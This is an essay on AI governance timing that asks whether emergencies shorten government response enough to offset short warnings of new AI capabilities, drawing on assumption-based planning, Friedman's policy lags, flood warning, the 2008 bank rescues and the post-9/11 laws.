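# Whether crises speed up government action enough to make up for short warnings about AI

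## What a warning gap is and where the time goes

Governments often learn of a danger before it can do harm, but they often need more time to prepare than the warning gives them. The *warning gap* is the extra time they need. Flood engineers and military planners have used versions of this idea for decades. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) policy because new AI abilities can appear within months, while passing laws, training staff and getting equipment usually take longer.

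Suppose safety testers find that a new AI system can break into the control software of water utilities without expert help. They expect that within six months anyone will be able to download an equally capable system. Securing the utilities would take two years, because officials have to understand the finding, a legislature has to grant money and powers, and engineers have to replace old equipment. The utilities would therefore be open to attack for eighteen months. A common reply is that such work takes two years only in quiet times, and that governments act within weeks in an emergency, so a short warning is enough. Whether that is right depends on which parts of the two years an emergency shortens.

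According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and carry out. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), which concerns African states, concludes from the same contrast that a response to AI-enabled attacks counts only if it is running within six to twelve months. That leaves states little except borrowing from partners who already have the means. The conclusion rests on a judgement that states could not build new capacity in time, however urgently they acted.

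*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the mismatch as an inequality, $\tau_{\rm AI} < \tau_{\rm response}$. Here $\tau_{\rm AI}$ is the usual time between deployments of important new capabilities, and $\tau_{\rm response}$ is the time needed to assess them and put an adequate response in place. The inequality can hold without anyone being in danger, because existing restrictions may already cover the new capability, or a developer may hold a system back until controls are ready. A warning gap is a narrower measure, given in months, that concerns one danger and one response.

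### Signposts

A warning helps only if somebody recognizes it. A *signpost* is an observable event, chosen in advance, that shows an assumption behind a plan is failing. The term is used in assumption-based planning, a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army around 1990. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) explain in *Assumption-Based Planning* that the Army had been extending current trends up to thirty years ahead, and that trends predict badly in very uncertain times. In their method, planners start with an existing plan and list the assumptions whose failure would force significant changes to it. They then pick out the assumptions that a plausible event could break within the planning period. For each of these, they choose signposts, as well as actions to help keep the assumption true and actions to prepare for its failure.

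Dewar, in a 2002 book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates this with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. A morning forecast of evening rain is a signpost. Phoning ahead for a table makes it more likely that one will be free, as the plan assumes, and asking a neighbour today about borrowing a car prepares for the diner's own car breaking down that night. In AI policy, the assumption that most needs a signpost is often that there will be enough time to act. A *capability jump*, meaning a rise in what AI systems can do that is larger or earlier than planners expected, would make that assumption false.

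Good signposts are unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues found them easier to define for technology than for politics. A weapon usually appears in demonstrations before an army fields it, and the interval is roughly known. But they could not name a number of peacekeeping missions that would clearly show the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman. AI has signposts of both kinds. A test in which a system breaks into a network is a fairly clear demonstration. But *The Closing Window* (2026) concedes that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a system could drive catastrophically dangerous AI research on its own.

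Dewar and colleagues also set out when a planner may safely wait. If warning is likely, the planner asks whether it will come early enough to complete the action. If no warning is likely, the planner asks whether the action can work quickly enough after the assumption has failed. The planner can safely wait if the answer is yes, and should otherwise consider acting now. To reply that governments move faster in emergencies is, in effect, to answer yes for every action at once. Dewar and colleagues ask about each action separately, which seems right, because a government might manage to send money within a week and still be unable to train a competent inspector within a year.

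### The four stages of a response

*Warning lead time* is the time between a usable warning and the moment the harm can occur. *Implementation time* runs from the same warning to a response that works in practice. We have to split implementation time into parts to see how an emergency affects it. Economists were the first to do this.

In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Milton Friedman divided the delay in steadying an economy into three lags: between the need for action and the recognition of that need, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects. He wanted taxes and benefits to adjust automatically, arguing that case-by-case decisions lengthen the first two lags.

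Friedman also noticed that the delay between recognition and action depends heavily on the policy tool. A central bank can buy or sell securities very quickly. A tax change takes much longer, even when officials have chosen it in advance, because taxpayers and administrators need new instructions and forms. Government spending on goods and services is probably slowest, because even planned projects can't be started efficiently overnight. Friedman thought legal or administrative reform could do little to shorten the lag between action and effect.

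Friedman counted the forms and the half-started projects as part of the delay before action. For dangers from AI it is worth separating them from the decision, because a decision needs agreement and a project needs people and materials. That gives four stages:

- The *recognition stage* is the time it takes to notice the problem. In the utilities example, officials check the testers' finding and accept it.
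- The *decision stage* is the time it takes to authorise action, which includes granting the money and the legal powers.
- The *building stage* is the time it takes to create the means, here the new control equipment and the crews to install it.
- The *effect stage* is the wait for those means to work. It can be nearly zero, as with a lock, or weeks, as with a vaccine.

The time each stage takes varies greatly with the type of response. A *stop order*, a government order that forbids or suspends an activity, may need almost no building. A *capacity-building response* needs new staff, equipment, factories, knowledge or organisations, so building may take up most of the time.

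There is a little direct evidence on how much of the second sort AI emergencies would demand. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) matched AI crisis scenarios with things a government might have to do, and judged whether it could do each within the scenario's timescale without specific preparation. In the vast majority of cases they judged that it could not. They rated governments somewhat more able to respond to crises involving biology or cyberattacks, because existing institutions could improvise part of the response, and less able to respond when people lose control of an AI system. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and treats the results as tentative, so they are informed opinion about where the problems are rather than measurements.

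### The arithmetic

With the stages in place, the gap is a simple sum:

$$\text{warning gap} = \text{recognition} + \text{decision} + \text{building} + \text{effect} - \text{warning lead time}$$

A result of zero or less means that there is no gap. The utilities example, with invented figures in months, works out as follows.

| | Recognition | Decision | Building | Effect | Warning lead time | Gap |
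|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | 2 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Crisis pace | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Instant recognition and decision | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

*Compression* is the shortening of a stage from its normal length during a crisis. Here the crisis compresses recognition and decision from fourteen months to two, which cuts the gap by two-thirds. That large gain explains why the reply about emergencies is attractive. But speeding up politics further could save only two more months. Even a government that understood and decided instantly would leave the utilities exposed for four months, because the building work would still take ten. To close the gap at crisis pace, engineers would have to finish that work in four months, or the warning would have to come six months earlier.

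A *floor* is the time a stage still takes no matter how much urgency, authority and money are applied to it. The gap can never be smaller than the sum of the floors minus the warning lead time, so how much of the gap remains depends on the stages that a crisis fails to shorten. The example assumes that the floor for building is ten months. In real cases that floor has to be estimated from evidence, and money may well lower it.

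The effect stage can also have a floor, as monetary policy shows. Batini and Nelson's *The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation* found that in British and American data for 1953 to 2001, monetary policy took over a year to reach its peak effect on inflation. The lag persisted through numerous changes in how both countries ran their policy, and better information processing and more sophisticated financial markets did not substantially shorten it. We can be fairly sure that a floor exists, but economists have long argued over how long such lags are. Hamburger's *The Lag in the Effect of Monetary Policy* (1971) contrasts Friedman's estimates, in which money growth turned 4 to 29 months before general business did, with those of a critic who expected the main direct effects within three to six months.

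The outcome is quite different if the government responds to the same crisis with a stop order. Suppose it forbids the release of the downloadable system and, generously, that it needs no new inspectors to enforce the order. At ordinary pace, recognition and decision take fourteen months, which leaves a gap of eight months. At crisis pace, they take two months, and the order arrives with four months to spare. If the order only postpones the release, the delay adds to the engineers' warning lead time.

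Adding up the stage times assumes that each stage starts only when the one before it ends. Stages can overlap through *at-risk spending*, which means paying for a later step before an earlier step has shown that it will be needed. The total time then depends on the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Warning lead time can also shrink. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) predicts that a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research would leave much less time for adaptation. Its proposals include standing emergency plans, which would save time on recognition and decision, and funding for better medical countermeasures against AI-enabled biological threats, which would get some of the building done early.

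### When the clock starts and stops

Flood engineers use a similar formula. The US Army Corps of Engineers (1996) defines actual warning time as the maximum potential warning time, counted from the start of the storm until the river reaches flood stage, minus the time spent recognising the threat and telling people about it. Nobody can use the full maximum because, as Dotson and Peters (1990) point out in *Hydrologic Aspects of Flood Warning*, treating the first rain as the warning would mean predicting a flood every time it rains.

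One study measured the trade-off between early warning and false alarms on a small creek in Nebraska, using 29 years of records and 16 floods. A low alarm threshold at an upstream gauge, 200 cubic feet of water per second, would have given at least half an hour's notice of 69 percent of the floods, but 29 of the 45 alarms would have been false. With a threshold of about 350 cubic feet per second, seven in ten alarms would have been genuine, but only 53 percent of the floods would have come with at least half an hour's notice.

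Choosing a signpost for AI involves the same trade-off. Starting the clock at the first worrying test result gives a long lead time but probably many false alarms, while starting it at a *warning shot*, an AI incident alarming enough to prompt action but not itself catastrophic, leaves less room for doubt and less time. The right starting point may differ by policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tying security and safety policies to demonstrations of capability, and labour-market policies to observable economic effects. But it cautions that if a government waits for workers to lose their jobs before building protections, those workers will be unprotected in the meantime.

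A response looks faster when it is timed from a later starting point. Suppose the government ignores the testers' warning for six months, until somebody attacks a utility, and then works at crisis pace. Counted from the attack, the response takes twelve months (one to recognise the problem, one to decide, ten to build) and no lead time is left, so the gap is twelve months. Counted from the warning, the response takes eighteen months and the lead time is six, so the gap is still twelve. Combining the response time from the attack with the lead time from the warning would wrongly give a gap of six months. The crisis row in the table holds only if the alarm comes while all six months of warning remain. Waiting for the crisis uses up those months, which is one reason why Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to build regulatory capacity before the need for it is plain.

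A measure of response time also has to run until a law is implemented, because passing it ends only the decision stage. In the example, newspapers could truthfully report that the government had acted within two months of the attack, but the utilities would still be exposed for another ten months.

Past emergencies tested different stages of government action, so together they can be used to check, stage by stage, the claim that crises speed it up. The bank rescues of 2008 and the laws after 11 September 2001 are mainly evidence about decisions and about the *policy window*, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. The laws also show how passing a measure compares with carrying it out. For building, the main cases are factory production in the Second World War, Operation Warp Speed (the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines) and the shortages of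 tests and protective equipment in early 2020. Companies' handling of security incidents provides a standard of comparison for governments. The AI incidents of 2026 are closest to the danger in question, but they are so recent that they show more about recognition and decision than about whether the responses work.

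## The 2008 bank rescues and how a crisis shortens a decision

In the autumn of 2008, the United States Congress took thirteen days to authorise $700 billion to rescue banks. The US Treasury had listed the same kinds of rescue that spring, when its officials thought Congress would approve none of them. The options had hardly changed, so the episode is good evidence of how a crisis affects the decision stage. It is also evidence about the later stages, because some measures that Congress approved quickly that year took months to reach anyone, and others reached almost no one.

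### A plan that nobody could propose

Henry Paulson became Treasury Secretary in the summer of 2006 and told his staff to prepare for a financial shock. One came in August 2007, when investors stopped buying short-term debt backed by mortgages and other loans. Another came in mid-March 2008, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend and the Federal Reserve financed its sale to a rival.

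After that weekend two Treasury officials, Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo on what to do if things got worse, which became known as "Break the Glass", after fire alarms kept behind glass. Swagel (2009), in *The Financial Crisis*, recalls more than a dozen versions in March and April. The government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure them, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a federal guarantee. Swagel and Kashkari had a $500 billion fund in mind. In April they and Paulson took the plan to Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, as McCormick recounts in *Break the Glass* (2023). Kashkari later described it as ten pages of concepts with no details.

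The Treasury had no legal authority to carry out any of the four options, and officials saw no chance of getting it from Congress while the economy was still growing. According to Swagel, they expected to succeed only once Paulson and Bernanke could say that the financial system was about to collapse, and by then it might be too late. In *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018), Jester, Nason and Norton, who worked on the rescue at the Treasury, give another reason for keeping quiet. If the Treasury asked for emergency powers and Congress refused, the refusal might start the panic that officials were trying to prevent.

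Congress does not bear all the blame, because the Treasury had only partly recognized the problem. In May 2007 its economists predicted that foreclosures would peak in 2008 and then subside, using a model that left out how badly lenders had checked borrowers in the preceding years. Staff at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, pointed out the omission. Conditions also seemed to be improving for several months in the spring of 2008.

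Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies that investors assumed the government would back, show how waiting for a crisis can make government action come too late. In the autumn of 2006 Paulson tried and failed to get a law giving their regulator more power. On 13 July 2008, with both companies in trouble, he asked Congress for that power and for money to support them. The law was in force by 30 July, seventeen days later. By Swagel's account it came too late to keep the companies solvent, and the government took control of them on 7 September. The crisis greatly sped up the decision, but the regulator's new power was meant to prevent the failure that persuaded Congress to grant it.

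### Thirteen days in Congress

Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank than Bear Stearns, went bankrupt on Monday 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with an emergency loan. Savers consider money market funds as safe as cash, but a large one then fell below its promised value of a dollar a share. Investors pulled roughly $200 billion out of such funds between 5 and 19 September, and big companies that borrowed from the funds told the Treasury they might not be able to pay their staff.

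On the evening of Thursday 18 September, Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for help, and on Saturday the Treasury sent Congress a three-page bill. The House of Representatives rejected an expanded version on 29 September, by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 share index fell almost 9 percent that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October. The House approved it on 3 October, by 263 votes to 171, and President Bush signed it that afternoon.

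These two weeks fit the political scientist John Kingdon's idea of a policy window. Nobody could overlook the problem, officials had a list of remedies, and politicians had become willing to act. The remedies had been available since April, but the attention and fear of blame came in September. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, think that the market's fall after the first vote wore down some of the resistance. That is plausible, since a member who voted no on 29 September could see the losses on the evening news. But the Senate had also added $150 billion in tax breaks, many unrelated to banking, to win over doubters. The bill gained 58 votes in the House between Monday and Friday, and we can't tell from the count alone how many came from fear and how many from the tax breaks.

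The memo probably sped up the rescues less than its fame suggests. It gave officials a shared list to go back to, which must have saved some argument, but it didn't include a draft law, a contract or a way of pricing mortgages. The Treasury had also worked for some time on a scheme to match private investment in banks, but by October there was almost no private investment to match, so staff had to design something else.

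### Why legislators hand over power

Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, find the same pattern in the 2008 rescue and the laws that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The executive acts first, under whatever old laws it can find, and then asks for new powers. Legislators trim the request but grant most of it. They argue that a legislature lacks the motive to act before a crisis, because no group of members gains much from pushing a bill about an uncertain future danger up a crowded agenda. Once the crisis begins, it lacks the capacity, because hundreds of members working through committees and two chambers cannot manage events that change by the day.

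They contrast this with a view they trace to James Madison, that Congress should debate first and the executive should act only on clear authority, except for stopgaps until Congress can meet. They argue that the delay from debate does more harm when events move faster. Economists urged Congress to take its time over Paulson's plan, and within weeks critics were complaining that the administration had been too slow.

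Congress can pass a law quickly without giving the executive everything it wants. Posner and Vermeule argue that the bargaining depends on which side is more impatient. The public holds a president responsible for a disaster, while blame for a failed bill is spread over many legislators, so the White House often makes concessions. In 2008 Congress released the money in stages, set up several layers of oversight and removed a clause that would have barred all court review. It also widened the bill's central power, allowing the Treasury to buy mortgage assets and, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chairman, any other financial instrument whose purchase it judged necessary for stability.

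Because of that wide wording, the Treasury could announce eleven days later that it would buy bank shares. Under a law confined to mortgages, it would have had to go back to Congress while markets were still falling. Delegation therefore shortens the first decision, because legislators don't have to settle the details, and it can remove the need for a second one.

Posner and Vermeule go further and argue that legislators and courts will, practically inevitably, give way to the executive in such a crisis. The evidence for that is weaker. They themselves discuss two legal scholars, Davidoff and Zaring, who think the same events show that law still constrained the government, which stretched its powers in one deal after another but never quite exceeded them. Posner and Vermeule reply that their theory predicts exactly such improvised deals under vague old statutes. The loan to AIG, which they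 consider in effect a purchase, rested on a law from 1932.

Swagel's account gives the other side some support. Paulson told his staff he would not hunt for a loophole, such as reinterpreting the July housing law to get at $300 billion of unused money, and wanted Congress's explicit endorsement. His officials also believed they had no power to force a bank to take government money, and they designed the scheme around that limit. Posner and Vermeule accept that the Bush administration deferred to Congress more in 2008 than in 2001, and attribute this mainly to its loss of popularity and credibility. If they are right, how much a crisis shortens a decision depends partly on how much people trust the officials seeking approval.

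### Why contracts were faster than auctions

Paulson had told Congress that he would buy mortgage assets, and Swagel insists that he meant it, but Paulson changed course within days of the law's passing. The two plans differed in what someone had to build to carry them out.

To buy the assets fairly, the Treasury had to work out what they were worth. There were more than 20,000 mortgage-backed securities, each backed by a separate pool of loans with different borrowers and default rates. Officials planned reverse auctions, in which banks would compete to sell at the lowest price. Congress had made these harder by requiring each seller to hand over warrants, which are rights to buy the seller's shares later at a set price. Each bid therefore combined mortgages with a potential stake in a particular bank, so two bids to sell identical mortgages were no longer comparable. The Treasury also needed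 systems to detect when a firm had sold enough to trigger limits on its executives' pay, and it hired an outside contractor whose staff, according to Swagel, did not understand why the form of the auction mattered. Jester and colleagues report advice that even test auctions, for a few hundred million dollars, would probably have to wait until December.

To buy shares in banks, the Treasury needed a standard contract and a large sum of money, and it had the money. Staff had barely started on the terms on Thursday 9 October and finished them by Monday 13 October. That Monday, Paulson summoned the heads of nine banks, which together held about 55 percent of American banking assets, and explained the offer to all of them at once. Each had an office in the building where he could consult his lawyers and board. All nine accepted, taking a total of $125 billion, and the Treasury announced the scheme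 the next day, four weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy.

Buying shares also did more for each dollar, so speed was not the only reason for the switch. Jester and colleagues estimate that a dollar of new capital supports between $8 and $12 of lending, while a dollar spent on mortgages takes a dollar of mortgages off a bank's books. Paulson later cancelled the auctions chiefly to save money for further emergencies, not because of speed. Swagel writes that they were essentially ready by late October, which was quick for such a complicated design. But they would not have provided much immediate help. Swagel expected purchases to level off at $5 billion or $10 billion a month and thought that at least $200 billion was necessary to make a difference. Reaching $200 billion at that pace would have taken between 20 and 40 months.

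The share purchases were quick partly because other organisations already had the powers and staff to support them. The Federal Reserve changed its rules so that the new shares would count as the strongest class of bank capital. The FDIC used an emergency exception to guarantee new bank debt. Even so, the Treasury started with nine large banks because it did not yet have the means to deal with thousands of small ones. It had to set up an office, borrow staff from across the government and bring in experts from private firms. By 27 January 2009 it had put $194.2 billion into 317 institutions, and by the end of that year it had invested in 707. In the earlier example of water utilities open to attack, a government could start with a few large operators in the same way only if they served most of the population.

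Finance is an unusually favourable case in the effect stage too. A bank can fail because depositors and lenders expect others to withdraw their money, so a credible promise to pay everyone can stop the run before the government has paid anything. After the announcements of 13 and 14 October, a common measure of banks' distrust of one another fell from nearly 3.5 percentage points to 1. That was still twice its level before Lehman failed, and in late November Citigroup needed another $20 billion and a guarantee on $306 billion of its assets. But much of the relief came from the announcement itself, whereas a promise to replace a utility's control system next year won't deter an attacker.

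### The slower parts of the same year

The same Congress or the same Treasury handled other measures in 2008, with very different results. Most of the dates in the table come from Swagel.

| Measure | Decision | What delivery required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for money market funds | 19 September, under existing powers | An existing Treasury fund | No further funds failed |
| Shares in banks | 3 October | Contracts and money, then an office to handle applicants | Nine banks agreed on 13 October; 317 institutions had money by late January |
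| Mortgage auctions | 3 October | Prices, bidding systems, a contractor | First small purchase expected in December; cancelled |
| Tax rebates for households | Mid-February | Cheques and electronic payments | Most money went out between 28 April and 11 July |
| Hope for Homeowners | 30 July | Lenders willing to accept losses | Few loans refinanced by mid-2009 |

The rebates were a comparatively easy task because the tax authority already knew where most households lived, and Swagel says its staff worked wonders. Even so, most of the money didn't start going out until about ten weeks after the president's signature.

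Hope for Homeowners failed for a different reason. It let borrowers replace their mortgage with a smaller, federally guaranteed one if the lender agreed to cut the debt to 87 percent of the home's current value. Congress's budget office expected it to help about 400,000 homeowners, but lenders had already told the Treasury that they disliked cutting debts, and Swagel recalls expecting it to help none. Staff from five agencies worked hard to set the programme up, but hardly anyone used it. The bank scheme was also voluntary, but it offered banks capital on terms that they would have been foolish to refuse. Hope for Homeowners asked lenders to take a loss and offered them little in return, so a faster vote would not have helped.

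Paying for mortgage relief with public money would have made participation more attractive, but the crisis did not speed up even the decision to do so. Treasury economists designed a subsidy for lower interest rates in October 2007, and a version of it took effect seventeen months later, in March 2009, under a new president. In between, politicians feared the anger of voters who had paid their own mortgages and did not want to bail out neighbours who had borrowed too much. According to Swagel, even in the autumn of 2008 members of Congress wanted the Treasury to spend money on preventing foreclosures but did not want to vote for it themselves. An emergency therefore seems to speed up decisions most when politicians expect to be blamed for delay, and much less when they expect to be blamed for acting.

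Some of the obstacles to mortgage relief were practical. The companies that collected mortgage payments had never expected to renegotiate loans in large numbers, and their contracts did not provide for it. The federal agency that insured mortgages was close to its capacity, and Congress had not paid for new computers. Long-term changes to risky mortgages rose from fewer than 50,000 a quarter in most of 2007 to more than 200,000 in the last quarter of 2008, so capacity did grow, but it took a year or more.

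Reforming financial regulation took longest. In September 2008 officials agreed that it was the wrong time to propose fundamental changes. Congress passed such changes in July 2010 as the Dodd-Frank Act, and regulators then spent years writing the detailed rules it required. For a law like this, writing the rules is part of the building stage, because banks cannot comply with a requirement until regulators have spelled it out.

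### What the haste cost

Calomiris and Khan object to how Congress used the two weeks or so it spent examining the rescue. Hearings kept to Paulson's proposal, and Congress did not invite independent witnesses with other views on whether or how to help the banks. The resulting law required the Treasury to seek the greatest possible help for homeowners while also considering the cost to taxpayers. These goals were hard to reconcile and would have put officials in an awkward position if they had bought the mortgages.

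Calomiris and Khan also think that the usual accounts understate the cost. In September 2008 Warren Buffett invested $5 billion in Goldman Sachs and received a 10 percent dividend, plus warrants covering the full amount. Three weeks later the government settled for 5 percent, rising to 9 percent after five years, and warrants covering 15 percent. It also let banks keep paying dividends to their ordinary shareholders. Calomiris and Khan add the risk to taxpayers, the encouragement to banks to gamble again, public resentment at the unfairness, and evidence of corruption in how officials ran the programme. They accept that markets, banks' health and lending all improved after the law passed, but say the overall costs and benefits are still hard to measure.

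The officials who ran the rescue have answers to much of this criticism. Jester and colleagues report that the government committed $250 billion to the banks and got back $275 billion, and that eight of the first nine recipients had repaid by December 2009. The terms were deliberately generous because officials could not compel healthy banks to join, and if only weak banks had taken the money, accepting it would have marked a bank as weak. Swagel adds that a request to buy shares in banks would have won no Republican votes in the House, so a fuller debate might have produced no law.

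The profit is real, but it doesn't settle the argument, because lending to a bank in a panic is a large risk even if the loan is repaid. The point about voluntary participation seems stronger to me than to the critics in only one respect, which is that it explains the cheap terms without appealing to haste. The narrow hearings and the conflicting instructions are better examples of the problems that speed caused.

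Moving fast also weakened Congress's trust in the Treasury. Congress had voted to buy mortgages, but the Treasury bought shares in banks instead, and by early November Swagel and his colleagues doubted that Congress would release the second half of the money. To get the law passed, Paulson and Bernanke had to say in public that the economy was in grave danger. Swagel believes that this contributed to the sudden stop in household and business spending that autumn, though he leaves open by how much. Calomiris and Khan, who criticise the rescues, suggest designing a programme of bank assistance in advance. Jester and colleagues, who defend them, likewise say that the best time to weigh the alternatives is before a crisis begins.

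### The crises that people remember

Looking only at emergencies that produced famous laws is a biased way to judge how fast governments move in a crisis, because it leaves out the emergencies that produced none. Posner and Vermeule compare two crises, and Congress passed sweeping legislation in both. Their comparison can therefore explain how such laws come about, but not how often a shock leads to one.

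The collapse of Bear Stearns, six months before Lehman's, is a useful check because it involved the same officials, the same Congress and much the same remedies. It frightened the Treasury into writing the "Break the Glass" memo, but the Treasury did not ask Congress for a bank rescue, and Congress did not pass one. In late 2008 the White House asked for a law to support the failing carmakers, and Congress did not pass it, even in the middle of the worst financial crisis in decades. The Treasury helped the carmakers anyway, with money from the bank rescue, because the October law defined a financial institution loosely enough to allow it.

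Bear Stearns may be the closer parallel for a warning shot from AI. Specialists understood that something serious had happened, but the Federal Reserve contained the damage over a weekend, and its new lending programme seemed to remove the risk of another sudden collapse. Most voters had lost nothing they could see. A dangerous AI incident that a company or an agency contains in time could likewise give legislators a clear warning but little pressure to act on it.

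## Why the laws after 11 September 2001 passed quickly and took years to carry out

Congress passed two major laws within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Authorization for Use of Military Force let the president use force against those who had carried out the attacks or sheltered the attackers. Congress passed it on 14 September, and President Bush signed it on 18 September (Vermeule 2008, *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*). The USA PATRIOT Act, a 342-page law on surveillance, money laundering, immigration and criminal procedure, passed on 25 October, and Bush signed it the next day.

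The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks, as Nojeim and Edgar (2005) noted in testimony for the American Civil Liberties Union. That figure understates how long such a law takes to prepare, because legislators and officials had proposed important parts of the act during the previous six years, and Congress had rejected some of them. It also excludes the time that agencies needed afterwards to write rules, hire people and install equipment.

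### Where the text came from

In a speech on 25 October, Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, traced several of the Patriot Act's provisions to older bills (*USA PATRIOT Act of 2001*, Congressional Record, 2001). One of them, the definition of domestic terrorism, is very similar to one in an amendment that Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed in May 1995, the month after a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City. The amendment would also have let the government use emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases. The Senate set it aside in a largely party-line vote, with Republicans against it.

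Some of the same people were involved both times. In an earlier speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *The Uniting and Strengthening America Act of 2001* (2001), Leahy recalled that Senator Orrin Hatch had argued in 1995 against expanding the wiretap laws further, and that Senator John Ashcroft had voted to set the amendment aside. By autumn 2001, Hatch was sponsoring the Senate's bill, and Ashcroft, now Attorney General, was pressing Congress to pass new surveillance powers quickly.

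The rules on pen registers have a longer documented history. A pen register records the numbers someone dials, and a trap-and-trace device records where incoming calls come from. Under the old law, a court could authorise them only within its own district, although a single call might pass through several companies across the country. In 1996 a hacker got into Defense Department computers through a computer at Harvard University. Investigators obtained an order for the local phone company, which could report only that the calls came from a long-distance carrier. By the time investigators applied for a second order, the hacker had disconnected and the carrier could not trace him.

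Leahy had introduced bills to update these rules in 1998, with Ashcroft as co-sponsor, and again in 1999 and 2000. The 2000 bill would have made a single order valid nationwide, extended the rules to computer networks and given judges real power to review applications. The Patriot Act made the first two changes but did not give judges that power.

Money-laundering legislation had a similar history. Senator Carl Levin's investigators had spent three years studying how criminals used American banks, holding three sets of hearings and publishing two reports. On 3 August 2001, five weeks before the attacks, Levin introduced a bill with five co-sponsors from both parties (Congressional Record, 2001). The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that each of the last several Congresses had looked at the money-laundering laws, but none had found enough support for a new one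 until September 2001.

Other provisions only extended existing powers. Since 1986, agents investigating ordinary crimes had been able to use roving wiretaps, which let them follow a person from phone to phone without a new order for each phone company. The Patriot Act allowed these wiretaps in foreign intelligence cases too. EPIC, a privacy group, reported in 1996 that the White House was asking for wider use of roving wiretaps, and that the House of Representatives had removed the wiretap provisions from a terrorism bill after civil liberties groups protested.

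The act did contain new powers. One allowed information from criminal investigations, including grand jury evidence and wiretaps, to be shared with intelligence, defence and immigration officials. Congress had kept criminal investigation and intelligence work apart since the 1970s, when a Senate inquiry exposed the FBI's spying on Martin Luther King and on antiwar groups. Leahy called the change the gravest departure from those safeguards and thought it had the most potential for abuse. He also objected that it covered a broad category of "foreign intelligence", not only terrorism.

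The 45 days don't include the earlier work on these provisions. Counting from Lieberman's amendment, the definition of domestic terrorism took more than six years to become law, and the pen register changes took about three. The attacks removed the opposition that had stopped earlier versions from passing, but the clauses had already been drafted. A government that faces a new danger without bills already drafted should expect a detailed law to take longer or be worse.

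Congress passed the authorisation of force within three days, even though it had no comparable stock of old bills to draw on. But the authorisation's main clause is a single sentence, and the soldiers and equipment to carry it out already existed. Drafting mattered much more for the Patriot Act, which had to fit hundreds of pages of changes into existing law.

Some of the Republicans' change of position may also be due to party politics rather than the attacks. The amendment they blocked in 1995 would have given new powers to a Democratic president, whereas in 2001 the president was a Republican.

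Attacks don't all speed up legislation to the same degree. After the Oklahoma City bombing, the Senate also skipped its committee stage to save time, yet President Clinton did not sign the resulting law until April 1996, a year after the bombing. A shock can even increase opposition. Vermeule cites Matthew Kahn's study of environmental disasters, including the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which found that legislators were less likely to vote for bills tied to the disaster. Kahn attributes this partly to such bills seeming extreme.

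### How much Congress resisted

Congress moved quickly but rejected much of what the White House first asked for. The White House's draft authorisation would have let the president use force to pre-empt any future terrorism or "aggression" against the United States, whoever was responsible. It also wanted the president to have standing authority to spend whatever he thought necessary to fight terrorism. Congressional leaders refused both requests and tied the use of force to the attacks of 11 September. Minutes before the vote, the White House asked for wording that would have allowed military force inside the United States, and Senate leaders refused.

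The Justice Department's draft of the Patriot Act would have let the Attorney General detain any foreigner indefinitely on national security grounds, without judicial review. The Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee refused to work on the draft. According to Vermeule, the final act cut the period to seven days and added a right to judicial review. Congress also set many of the more controversial powers to expire on 31 December 2005. When a White House negotiator objected, Tom Daschle, the Senate's Democratic leader, asked whether the president would veto the bill, and the negotiator conceded that the president would not.

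As in 2008, the side in the greater hurry made the concession. Vermeule adds that a quick agreement does not show that one side got its way. In standard bargaining theory, two rational parties who understand each other's position reach a deal at once, and their relative impatience affects its terms but not its timing.

Vermeule's third case is Britain's response to the London bombings of July 2005. Tony Blair's government asked Parliament to let police hold terrorism suspects for ninety days without charge, up from fourteen. Blair refused to compromise, members of his own party rebelled in November, and Parliament allowed twenty-eight days. Vermeule contrasts these emergency laws with the Military Commissions Act, which Congress passed in 2006 in calmer conditions and which gave the Bush administration almost everything it proposed. He admits that the administration may have asked for less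 by then.

Critics who say the law was rushed object to how Congress reached its decision. *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (History News Network, 2005), by a New York Law School professor, says that most House Democrats did not receive a copy of the bill until shortly before the vote. The House leadership had replaced its own committee's bill at the last minute with a near-copy of the Senate's, which the House passed by 337 votes to 79, as IEEE Spectrum's *Bush and Congress Converge on Antiterrorist Legislation* reported. Ashcroft spent an hour and three-quarters before Leahy's committee at its hearing on 25 September. He had still not answered members' written questions when the Senate took up the final bill a month later.

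The two sides are mostly answering different questions, because one compares the new laws with the White House's first drafts and the other compares them with the law on 10 September. Congress cut a great deal from the drafts but still handed over large new powers, as Posner and Vermeule themselves accept. Neither comparison settles whether members understood what they were voting for, and the critics have the better evidence on that question. Haste probably did the least harm to provisions that Congress had argued about for years, and the most to new ones such as information sharing.

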